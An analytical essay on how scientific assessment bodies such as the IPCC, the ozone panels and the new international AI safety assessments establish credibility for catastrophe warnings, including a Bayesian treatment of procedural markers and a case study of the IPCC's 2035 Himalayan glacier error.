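# How scientific assessment bodies establish credibility for catastrophe warnings

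## What scientific assessment bodies do, and the cases compared

A scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, made to inform decisions. Governments commission one when a policy question depends on research that is too extensive and technical for their own officials to digest. The best-known producer is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has been reporting on global warming since 1990. Other bodies have done similar work on the ozone layer, biodiversity and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

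Several of these bodies have warned of catastrophe, sometimes decades ahead of the harm. Officials who read such a warning can seldom check the atmospheric chemistry or computer science behind it. They can much more easily find out who wrote it, whether outsiders reviewed it, and what happened to the views of members who disagreed. A good process may be a reason to believe the warning, or it may only make people more willing to believe it. This problem arises with warnings about climate change, ozone depletion, nuclear winter and AI.

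### Assessments, papers, advice and petitions

In *Designing effective assessments*, a report for the European Environment Agency, Eckley (2001) describes an assessment as a process in which experts organise, evaluate and integrate scientific information and present it to decision-makers. Assessments usually produce a long report, but they need not. The IPCC assessment of that time involved more than 1,000 scientists and produced long volumes. Modellers working for Europe's convention on long-range air pollution gave negotiators feedback on their options and produced few formal reports.

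A research paper reports a new measurement or calculation. The journal's referees judge whether it is sound enough to print, and nobody expects it to give rival results a full hearing. An assessment has to cover the whole literature, including the parts its authors find unconvincing. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), lead authors should identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, together with the arguments for them. An assessment adds no new results, so if only a handful of groups have studied a danger, even a thousand reviewers cannot make the assessment much stronger than those groups' research.

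An advisory opinion, meaning expert advice to a client, goes further and recommends a course of action. A health ministry that asks a committee whether to vaccinate infants against a disease wants a yes or a no, and to give one the committee has to weigh costs and values along with the evidence. The IPCC, by contrast, defines its summaries as relevant to policy but neutral on it. Assessment and advice have never been cleanly separated, though. According to the IPCC's own history, the UN General Assembly asked the new panel in December 1988 to prepare recommendations as well as a review. At the Copenhagen workshop that Eckley wrote up, some participants wanted to keep policy out of assessments altogether, while others thought that any report that frames a problem sends a soft policy signal, whether or not it is meant to.

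Petitions are even less like scientific assessments. A petition collects signatures for a statement and relies mostly on them to persuade. *Climate Change and the Integrity of Science* (Cook, 2010) drew attention to a letter in *Science* from 255 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, including 11 Nobel laureates. Such a letter is good evidence of what its signatories think, but the signatures don't show which studies they weighed, what objections they considered, or how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

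### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The usual vocabulary for judging assessments comes from a Harvard project on global environmental assessment, which had examined more than 12 assessment processes by 2001. The researchers found it nearly impossible to define an "effective" assessment, so they started with assessments that had plainly failed to influence policy and sorted the reasons for failure into three groups. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting scheme at length, and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) summarizes it.

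In this scheme, information is credible if its audience perceives it as meeting "standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy". It is legitimate if affected parties judge that the process was fair and took account of their interests and views. It is salient if it is relevant to a decision the audience faces. A forecast of total rainfall, for example, is of limited use to a farmer who needs to know when the rain will come.

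An assessment can do well on one of these and badly on another. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored because they had little interest in the questions it answered. They also cite the early IPCC. Its founders gave priority to peer review and vetting participants, and developing countries then complained about the lack of third-world scientists in the process.

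Improving one attribute can also weaken another, as the IPCC's current dispute over the timeline for its seventh round of reports shows. More than 30 governments want the reports in time for UN climate talks in November 2028, which would make them more salient. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China are among those pressing for more time so that scientists from less-resourced countries can contribute, which would make the reports more legitimate. Motives are in dispute, and the first group's statement, which Reuters reported in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), alludes to "entrenched interests". But the trade-off would exist even if everyone were sincere. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), an online session in December 2026 settled the 2027 budget and put off the decision on the timeline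 again.

Cash and colleagues treat all three attributes as judgements that particular audiences make by their own standards. Some later work leaves out the audience. *From regional climate models to usable information* (2024) defines information as credible if it meets the standards, without mentioning an audience. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018) draws on the same scheme but replaces credibility with "quality". The two senses of credibility need different names. Perceived credibility is how far an audience believes a source. Warranted credibility is how far the evidence, and the way the experts handled it, justify believing the source.

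The philosopher Kristina Rolin (2024), in *Earning epistemic trustworthiness*, separates actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness in much the same way, and points out that scientists can have one without the other. She describes a 2017 survey experiment which suggested that scientists may lose credibility with the public when they acknowledge their values. A 2022 replication attempt by other researchers found no such penalty, and some sign that scientists who disclosed a concern for public health gained trust. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled, but an audience's belief can shift without any change in the data.

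People can also distrust a body whose credibility is warranted, and they are not always mistaken to do so. Rolin argues that members of groups whom scientists have mistreated, for instance in medical experiments without consent, can have good reason to distrust scientific experts. In her view, trustworthiness is always relative to a particular person or group, and it has a moral side as well as a technical one. Warranted credibility is narrower because it concerns only the evidence and how it is handled. Much of what worries Rolin falls under legitimacy instead.

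The Harvard researchers studied which assessments influenced their users, and they inferred the three attributes from what participants considered effective. An assessment could therefore score well on all three and still be wrong about the climate.

### Procedural markers

People who cannot evaluate the science for themselves judge it by proxy, as Cash and colleagues observe: by the process, by who took part, and by the past record of the organisations involved. A procedural marker is a proxy of a restricted kind, namely a publicly checkable feature of how experts produced a claim. A chairman's fame is not one. Six markers matter for the cases here:

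- External review: experts who did not write the text read it in draft and comment on it.
- Calibrated language: the authors use uncertainty words that they have tied in advance to defined probabilities or defined levels of confidence.
- Recorded dissent: the body puts on record expert views that depart from its stated finding.
- Government acceptance: states formally endorse the finished report or its summary.
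- Comparison with measurements: researchers check earlier predictions against what instruments later recorded.
- Independent repetition: separate groups redo the work, with their own models or data, and see whether the result survives.

An assessment body need only change its rules to adopt review, calibrated language, a practice of recording dissent and a vote by governments. Measurements and repeat studies mostly come from outside the body, often years later, and are sometimes impossible.

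"Publicly checkable" is a demanding standard. The IPCC meets it by posting the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses on its website once it has accepted a report, so anyone can look up an objection and see what the authors did about it. When an organisation says only that outside experts have looked at its work, readers can check much less.

Even a real marker of credibility, such as expert review, covers only part of the assessment process. Staff at the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined a portion of the IPCC's 2007 volume on climate impacts, which had been through the panel's review. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013) reports that one of the most common weaknesses they found was that the authors had not made their expert judgements transparent enough. In places, readers could not see how the authors got from the literature to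 the conclusion, even though they could see that reviewers had commented.

A marker is evidence for a claim only to the extent that sound claims are more likely to have it than unsound ones. Rolin makes a similar point about degrees and titles, arguing that trust based on them can hardly be rational when they don't reflect competence.

### The cases

The comparison takes in four standing or recurring assessments and one scientific claim that never had a standing body of its own.

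| Case | Began | Sponsor | Product | Catastrophe at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 1988 | UN Environment Programme and World Meteorological Organization | Assessment reports every five to seven years | Severe and partly irreversible climate change |
| Ozone assessments | 1985; under the Montreal Protocol since 1989 | The same two UN bodies, with national and European agencies | Assessments at least every four years | Loss of the ozone layer |
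| Nuclear winter studies | 1982–83 as research; major assessments from 1985 | No single sponsor | Research papers, then separate assessments | Darkness, cold and famine after a nuclear war |
| AI Safety Report | 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, with a UK secretariat | Interim report in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 | Loss of control over AI; use of AI for mass harm |
| UN AI panel | 2025 | UN General Assembly | Preliminary report in 2026, full report due in 2027 | Catastrophic harm from AI alone or from malicious users |

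The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. The IPCC has 195 member states and does no original research. Hundreds of experts write its reports. The first report appeared in 1990, in three volumes on the science, the impacts and the possible responses. IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the General Assembly noted the findings and decided in the same year to start negotiating a climate convention. Each volume now opens with a Summary for Policymakers, a short text that governments approve line by line.

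The ozone assessments grew out of work published in 1974 by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who argued that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone there. That ozone shields the surface from ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would increase skin cancer and eye disease, and harm crops and marine life. In 1985 NASA, the two UN bodies and several other agencies produced a joint international assessment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limits these chemicals, required its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years from 1990. A Scientific Assessment Panel has reported to them since 1989.

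Nuclear winter began as a research claim that several bodies later assessed. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war would block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that the land beneath could cool enough to freeze in summer. Their paper in *Science* introduced the name "nuclear winter". Committees of the US National Research Council and the International Council of Scientific Unions assessed the claim separately and reported in the mid-1980s, and a group of experts assessed it for the UN Secretary-General in 1988. None of these groups was a permanent institution like the IPCC. "The nuclear winter warning" can mean the 1983 paper or any of the assessments.

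Before either of the present AI bodies existed, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, and listed the IPCC and the UN Environment Programme's Scientific Assessment Panel as similar institutions. They expected difficulties because there was little research on advanced AI for the commission to assess and because it would have to resist politicisation. The group included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies building advanced AI.

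Bengio went on to chair the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Countries and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair. The dangers the report covers include the use of AI in biological or cyber attacks and loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it.

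The General Assembly established the newer AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio, who also leads the AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two bodies is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be. The UN (2026) announced the panel's preliminary report on 1 July as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The claim to be first is questionable, since the AI Safety Report had by then appeared three times.

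In the same announcement, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. This is a co-chair's statement in a press release, not one of the panel's findings. The warning is unusual because it is about the lack of a guarantee and leaves open how likely the harm is, whereas Molina and Rowland named a chemical and a mechanism, and the nuclear winter papers gave temperatures.

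## Why a sound procedure might be evidence for a warning

Someone who cannot check a scientific warning has to judge the people who issued it. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman thinks the philosopher John Hardwig was too pessimistic when he argued in the 1980s that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a layperson may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that the expert's are good.

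True and false warnings of catastrophe can sound alike. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likened people who fear catastrophe from AI to the apocalypse cults of the Western millenarian tradition. Both do foretell ruin and ask everyone to change their ways, but so did the chemists who warned about the ozone layer, and they were right. Anyone who wants to answer Andreessen, or to agree with him on better grounds, needs a test that doesn't depend on how apocalyptic a warning sounds.

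### What an outsider can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might have about rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople mostly can't evaluate experts' arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the technical premises are true. But they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as a delicate indicator, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

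Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence counts against Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, and would also count against a researcher whose grants depend on people taking the danger seriously. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for outsiders to detect. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates its evidence to improve its funding prospects.

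Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can sometimes check a statement later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses has therefore demonstrated expertise even to people who can't follow the calculations. Nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting the end of civilisation, so someone who warns of catastrophe has to build one from smaller predictions.

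Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a checklist that anyone with a high-school education and web access can use to judge someone's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, meaning willingness to answer to other inquirers. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople up to the leaders of the field. She gives most weight to people who are active in research on the subject itself, and little to a doctorate in some other science. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picking and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

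In Anderson's scheme, irresponsible experts evade peer review, for instance by taking their ideas to the press or to politicians before making their case to other experts. They also repeat claims without responding to refutations. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

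The last step is to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using surveys of the literature, surveys of the experts and consensus reports by leading scientists. Anderson tried this on climate change, starting from Wikipedia, and found all three, including a 2004 literature survey in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement where there is no consensus yet.

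That advice is awkward for warnings, which are most useful before the harm occurs and so often before experts agree. Thinking in degrees of belief helps. An official who gives a warning a 20% chance of being right has not accepted it, but may still have good reason to take precautions.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Experts can agree for bad reasons, too. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, looks for the best explanation of a consensus. The experts may know something. They may also have been lucky, share a bias, or have decided to present a united front. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree:

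- Social calibration: the experts use the same evidential standards, formalism and basic picture of what they are studying. Otherwise they may not be agreeing about the same thing. At the UN population conference in Cairo in 1994, on one account that Miller cites, delegates reached agreement partly by leaving phrases such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the view, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
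- Social diversity: people with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money hold the view.

Miller argues that varied evidence cannot substitute for a variety of people. Suppose population studies and chemical studies both indicate that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer, and scientists agree. If it then emerges that tobacco companies supported all of the studies, the evidence looks as varied as before, but the companies' influence explains the consensus better than knowledge does.

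Goldman requires experts to form their views at least partly independently of each other before their agreement can count for more than one opinion. Miller objects that critical discussion improves a group's conclusions even though it makes the members' views depend on one another. For assessments, this disagreement seems small. Goldman gives no extra weight to people who simply go along, but he allows for an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague never considered, and agrees only after rebutting them. Assessment authors are supposed to do roughly that.

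### The argument, with invented numbers

These criteria concern people and communities. The parallel argument about procedures is short:

1. Sound warnings pass certain procedures more often than unsound ones do.
2. Outsiders can observe whether a warning has passed.
3. So an outsider who learns that a warning has passed should believe it more than before.

In this argument, a warning is sound if the evidence supports it as stated. A sound warning may be that a disaster has only a 5% chance of happening, so someone can be confident that the warning is sound without expecting the disaster.

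How much more should the outsider believe? Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 warnings are sound, so that before learning anything else an outsider gives each one a 10% chance. Suppose also that 90% of the sound warnings and 45% of the unsound ones have passed external review. That makes 90 sound warnings and 405 unsound ones, or 495 in all. The chance that a reviewed warning is sound is therefore 90 out of 495, or about 18%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

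P(sound | passed) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) ≈ 0.18

How much passing the procedure raises the odds that a warning is sound depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Since 90% is twice 45%, passing doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9. A procedure that 99% of sound warnings pass provides no evidence if 99% of unsound ones also pass. The starting odds matter just as much. A reader who shares Andreessen's opinion and starts at 1% would end up at about 2%, so one good review seldom converts a sceptic, and the sceptic isn't necessarily being unreasonable.

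Failing to pass has a larger effect in this example. Of the 505 warnings without review, only 10 are sound, so the outsider's belief should fall from 10% to about 2%. But this holds only if every warning had the same opportunity to be reviewed.

### Markers from the same people

If six markers each doubled the odds, the probability that a warning with all six is correct would rise from 10% to about 88%. People who trust a warning more because it has many markers are doing something like this calculation, which is usually wrong.

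Goldman proves the corresponding point about experts. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. Learning that a second expert, Y, agrees multiplies that ratio by a further one:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

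Y's agreement with X is extra evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If X is a guru and Y a blind follower, the probability that Y agrees is 1 in both cases, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong.

The same holds for markers as for experts. Suppose the committee that arranged the review in the invented example also chooses the uncertainty words, and that among warnings that have passed review, 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones use calibrated language. Then 81 sound and 324 unsound warnings have both markers, so a warning with both has a 20% chance of being sound. Multiplying as if the markers were independent would have given 31%. If the committee adds calibrated words to every draft it approves, the second marker adds no evidence and the chance stays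 at 18%.

### Whether sound warnings pass more often

Goldman, Anderson and Miller argue from principles and cases. None of them measures how often sound and unsound warnings pass review, so their work provides no measured rates to replace the 90% and 45%. Some sociologists of science give reasons to suspect that the gap between the two rates is small.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) describes how scientists set science apart from its rivals by attributing selected qualities to it. He calls this boundary-work, and thinks the choice of qualities depends on what will win authority and resources. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was empirical when he contrasted it with religion, and theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering.

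Gieryn's most relevant case is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its champion, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist, but the city's anatomists told the public that he was not one. Edinburgh University denied him the chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely let them debate. The British Association for the Advancement of Science would not give him a section. Combe complained that most of the experts had expressed contempt for phrenology before they judged it, and the anatomists did have reputations and posts to protect. Someone judging by procedure alone would have seen phrenology fail at every institution without knowing how much the evidence contributed to that failure.

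*Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) examines a similar problem inside government, in disputes over the regulation of carcinogens in the United States. Jasanoff found that the parties drew the line between science and policy in whatever way gave them the right to interpret the science, and that "peer review" was one of the terms they contested. If the parties can dispute what counts as peer review, then a statement that something has passed it may partly reflect which side won that dispute.

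Still, a procedure can serve its users' interests and also track the truth, and it deserves more weight when its outcome can embarrass the people who run it. Gieryn himself refuses to accuse the anatomists of bad faith, or to reduce what scientists say about science to self-interest. Phrenology was also wrong, and there was evidence of this at the time. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that seemed to show the opposite, and Combe responded that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton's results were a much better reason to doubt phrenology than the locked lecture halls.

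According to a more radical version of the objection, scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with each other and never reflect nature. Goldman accepts that if this were so, a second scientist's agreement would never add anything. But it would undermine the credibility of scientists inside and outside the official procedures equally, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer the outsiders.

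Jasanoff argues in *Judgment Under Siege* that the assessments governments now ask for typically have no single correct outcome that everyone would accept. If so, it is unclear what a sound warning would be. This seems right about questions such as how much cancer risk a society should tolerate, where the answer depends largely on values. It is less convincing about whether a chemical destroys ozone, which has an answer whether or not anyone agrees on it. A good procedure is therefore better evidence for the factual part of a warning than for the policy that often accompanies it.

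### Whether outsiders can see what happened

Anderson's demonstration worked because climate science is large and well documented. In other fields, the visible procedure can mislead. Miller describes a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed sharply about safe levels of exposure and concealed this by issuing a consensus statement. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Anderson names reports by the same academy as a sign of consensus, and a reader applying her checklist in 1956 would probably have rated the geneticists highly.

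Published review records like the IPCC's make this kind of concealment harder.

Publicity also creates a problem, because once officials rely on markers, people with unsound warnings have a reason to acquire those markers. If the pass rate for unsound warnings in the invented example rose from 45% to 90%, then 900 of the 1,000 warnings would pass, 90 of them sound, and the chance that a warning that passed review was sound would be back at 10%. Markers that are hard to fake, such as a record of accurate atmospheric forecasts, should keep their value longer than favourable reviews, since an organisation can find friendly reviewers in a few weeks.

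Some philosophers would abandon lay assessment of experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) disputes that laypeople will reliably reach better-justified judgements by trying to settle which expert to believe. Anderson thinks Americans can apply her criteria but are often unwilling to, because of irresponsible media, social circles sorted by party and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings offend their values. These worries are most serious for a citizen working alone with a search engine. A ministry can assign staff to read the review record, though they may share the same loyalties.

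### Established and young fields

Procedures also favour established fields. The upper rungs of Anderson's ladder require citations, major grants, prizes and offices in professional societies, all of which take decades to build up. A field can have all of these and still be wrong for a long time. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, Miller recounts, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory, which blamed bacteria. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they could from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics. In 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for their work. While the consensus lasted, the people who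 were right worked at the margins and had lower status than the eminent supporters of the acid theory.

The drop from 10% to 2% in the invented example assumed that every warning could have been reviewed. In a young field, there may be no body to review warnings of a certain kind. Sound and unsound warnings then both lack the marker, so an outsider learns nothing from its absence and should keep their belief at 10%. So it matters why the marker is missing. Anderson counts it against researchers if they refuse to share data without good reason or don't submit their work to peer-reviewed journals, but researchers whose field has no assessment body have not avoided review in this way.

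A field's youth excuses a lack of evidence, but a warning that nobody has been able to test still keeps its initial probability, which may be very low for an extraordinary claim. Young fields can also fall short of Miller's diversity condition. If most researchers took up the study of a danger because they already feared it, their agreement that it is serious adds little evidence, since they would probably have agreed anyway.

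## Formal review: who writes an assessment and who checks it

External review at the IPCC takes years and involves thousands of people. The published record documents the process, including its failure to catch a plainly false claim about glaciers.

### From outline to final draft

The IPCC's member states elect a Bureau of about 30 people to lead each round of reports. A scoping meeting of scientists, officials and other users drafts an outline for each volume. The member states then decide whether to go ahead, and they agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Fixing the outline this early has a drawback. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies, points out that governments often want to know about topics with little research behind them, such as the cost of adapting to climate change. Scientists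 should not feel obliged to cover such topics when there is no evidence to assess.

Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors. The Bureau members in charge of the volume choose mostly from these lists, though they can add experts whose publications they know. Under the panel's rules, each team should reflect a range of scientific views, balance men and women, mix newcomers with veterans, and normally include at least two people from developing countries. Some scientists from those countries told the InterAcademy Council that their governments did not always nominate the best candidates, either for political reasons or because officials did not know who they were.

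Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a whole chapter and lead authors for parts of it. They can enlist contributing authors to supply text, graphs or data. The work then goes through four stages:

1. The authors write a first draft. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it.
2. The authors revise the chapter and send a second draft to experts and governments, who have at least eight weeks. Each government submits a single combined set of comments.
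3. The authors prepare a final draft. Governments accept it, and approve its summary line by line.
4. The IPCC publishes the review record.

Governments used to nominate the expert reviewers. For the 2007 report, the working groups, which each produce one of the three volumes, began inviting experts to sign up online, and the panel endorsed this practice at a meeting in Kampala (IPCC, 2011). Open invitations bring in a wider range of critics, but they also mean that a large number of reviewers is weak evidence of how much the reviewers know.

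Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the material they oversee. They help find reviewers, make sure the authors properly consider every substantive comment, advise on controversial points and submit a written report. The lead authors have the final say on the text, so a review editor who thinks they have ignored a good objection can press them to address it but cannot rewrite the chapter.

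By the IPCC's count, its 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and review editors. It cited more than 14,000 publications and received more than 78,000 review comments, or over 300 per author or editor.

### Unreviewed sources and conflicts of interest

Much of the evidence an assessment needs is never published in a journal. According to an analysis of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 report, cited by the InterAcademy Council, journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on impacts and 36% in the volume on responses. The rest included company reports, government statistics and conference papers. If the IPCC had excluded all such sources, its authors could have written little about topics such as how farmers are adapting.

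The IPCC allows sources that have not been peer reviewed but makes authors responsible for checking their quality. For the 2007 report, authors also had to mark these sources as not peer reviewed in the reference list. The InterAcademy Council searched the report for these marks and found few.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 that covers the panel's leaders, lead authors, review editors and their support staff. They must disclose professional and financial interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion is not a conflict under the policy if the person who holds it doesn't stand to gain from it. The IPCC tries to address strong opinions by choosing authors who hold different ones. The policy doesn't cover ordinary reviewers, who can comment but not decide anything.

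### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Asia chapter of the 2007 volume on impacts stated on page 493 that glaciers in the Himalaya were receding faster than glaciers anywhere else. It put the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035, and perhaps sooner, at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence projected that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

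A reader didn't need to know glaciology to see that glaciers can't both disappear and cover 100,000 square kilometres. A glaciologist would also have known that the Himalayan glaciers covered only about 33,000 square kilometres to begin with. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley (2010) calculated that to vanish by 2035, they would have had to lose ice 25 times faster after 1999 than in the previous four decades.

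The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. Cogley traced the claim from there to a 1999 news story in *New Scientist*, and from that to an unpublished study that didn't say when the glaciers would disappear. The sentence about area seems to come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350.

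Yale Climate Connections (2010) found a closer match for the chapter's wording in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine, which had printed almost the same sentences in April 1999, including the year 2035. The magazine's table of retreating glaciers also contained an arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but someone had divided by 21 years and got 135. The IPCC's table has the same wrong figure, while the WWF report has the right one. Yale Climate Connections suggests that an author copied the magazine's text into a draft and that somebody later added the WWF report as its source. The article calls this speculation, but it is hard to see how else the IPCC's table could have got the magazine's mistake.

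### What the reviewers noticed

Six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft, and according to the InterAcademy Council none of them criticised it. Experts made 12 comments on the section in the second draft, and governments made four. Several of these comments should have been enough to keep the claim from being published.

| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | Change to the text |
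|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The glaciers cannot disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres | They had missed this | None |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seem to be growing; she suggested papers to cite | They could not get hold of the papers and would consider them later | None |
| An expert reviewer | The table lists only Himalayan glaciers, so it cannot show that they are receding fastest | They had revised the section | None |
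| Government of Japan | Questioned how probable the melting was | They had made appropriate revisions | "Likely" added to the sentence about area only |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | The section has only one reference | They had added more | Two references added, including the WWF report |

Hanson's comment may have made matters worse. She asked for better sourcing, and the authors added a reference that made the claim look better supported than it was. Yale Climate Connections compared the authors' replies with the final text and found that the authors said they had made revisions in response to eight comments, but had not changed the text in five of those cases.

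Fowler's papers would have helped. The InterAcademy Council looked up two relevant articles and found that both described glaciers in the Karakoram expanding or thickening. It concluded that the authors had not carefully considered thoughtful comments or properly evaluated a source that had not been peer-reviewed, and that the review editors had not made them consider the comments carefully.

The workload explains some of this. The 2007 volume on impacts drew over 40,000 comments from 1,181 experts and 41 governments, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* page. The Asia chapter received 1,553 of them over two drafts and had ten coordinating and lead authors to answer them. Daniel Murdiyarso, one of the chapter's two review editors, was also an editor of the volume's Technical Summary, which repeated part of the glacier paragraph. In a late sign-off letter reproduced by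 Climate Audit (2008), his co-editor on that summary apologised for having been "overwhelmed by the mass of review comments" but confirmed that the review had properly followed the IPCC's procedures. Such a sign-off is weak evidence that anyone has checked a particular paragraph.

None of the expert comments quoted by the InterAcademy Council and Yale Climate Connections says outright that 2035 was impossible. The people best placed to say so were writing another volume of the same report. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that the 2007 volume on physical science had a valid 45-page chapter on snow and ice. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and one of that volume's lead authors, says he warned the IPCC about the mistake in 2006. Murari Lal, one of the Asia chapter's coordinating lead authors, denied receiving any such letter, according to a newspaper report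 quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010). Whoever is right, the warning depended on one scientist happening to see a paragraph outside his own volume and writing to the right person.

The government of India objected to a statement about the glaciers in the draft Summary for Policymakers, calling it a very drastic conclusion that needed a reference or should be deleted. The authors replied that they had removed the boxes and cut each region to eight or ten lines. The statement was dropped, but it may have been cut for length rather than because anyone accepted India's point. The 2035 claim did not appear in any of the published summaries for policymakers.

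### The correction

The claim stood for nearly three years, during which the IPCC's chairman repeated it. It was discredited after *Science* reported in November 2009 on an Indian government paper that disputed the melting. Cogley's letter went online on 20 January 2010. On the same day, the IPCC (2010) said in a statement that a paragraph in the 938-page volume relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. The IPCC defended the report's broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century and leave less water for people downstream.

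It did not mention the year 2035 or say that the claim was false. Skeptical Science's *Himalayan glaciers* reports the InterAcademy Council's criticism that the IPCC took more than a month to respond and never explicitly retracted the claim. In February 2010, according to Yale Climate Connections, anyone could still download the section with no sign that it contained an error.

Outsiders found the mistake by tracing its sources, with little help from the published review comments. But without those comments, nobody outside the IPCC could have told whether the reviewers had missed the problem or the authors had ignored them.

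### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

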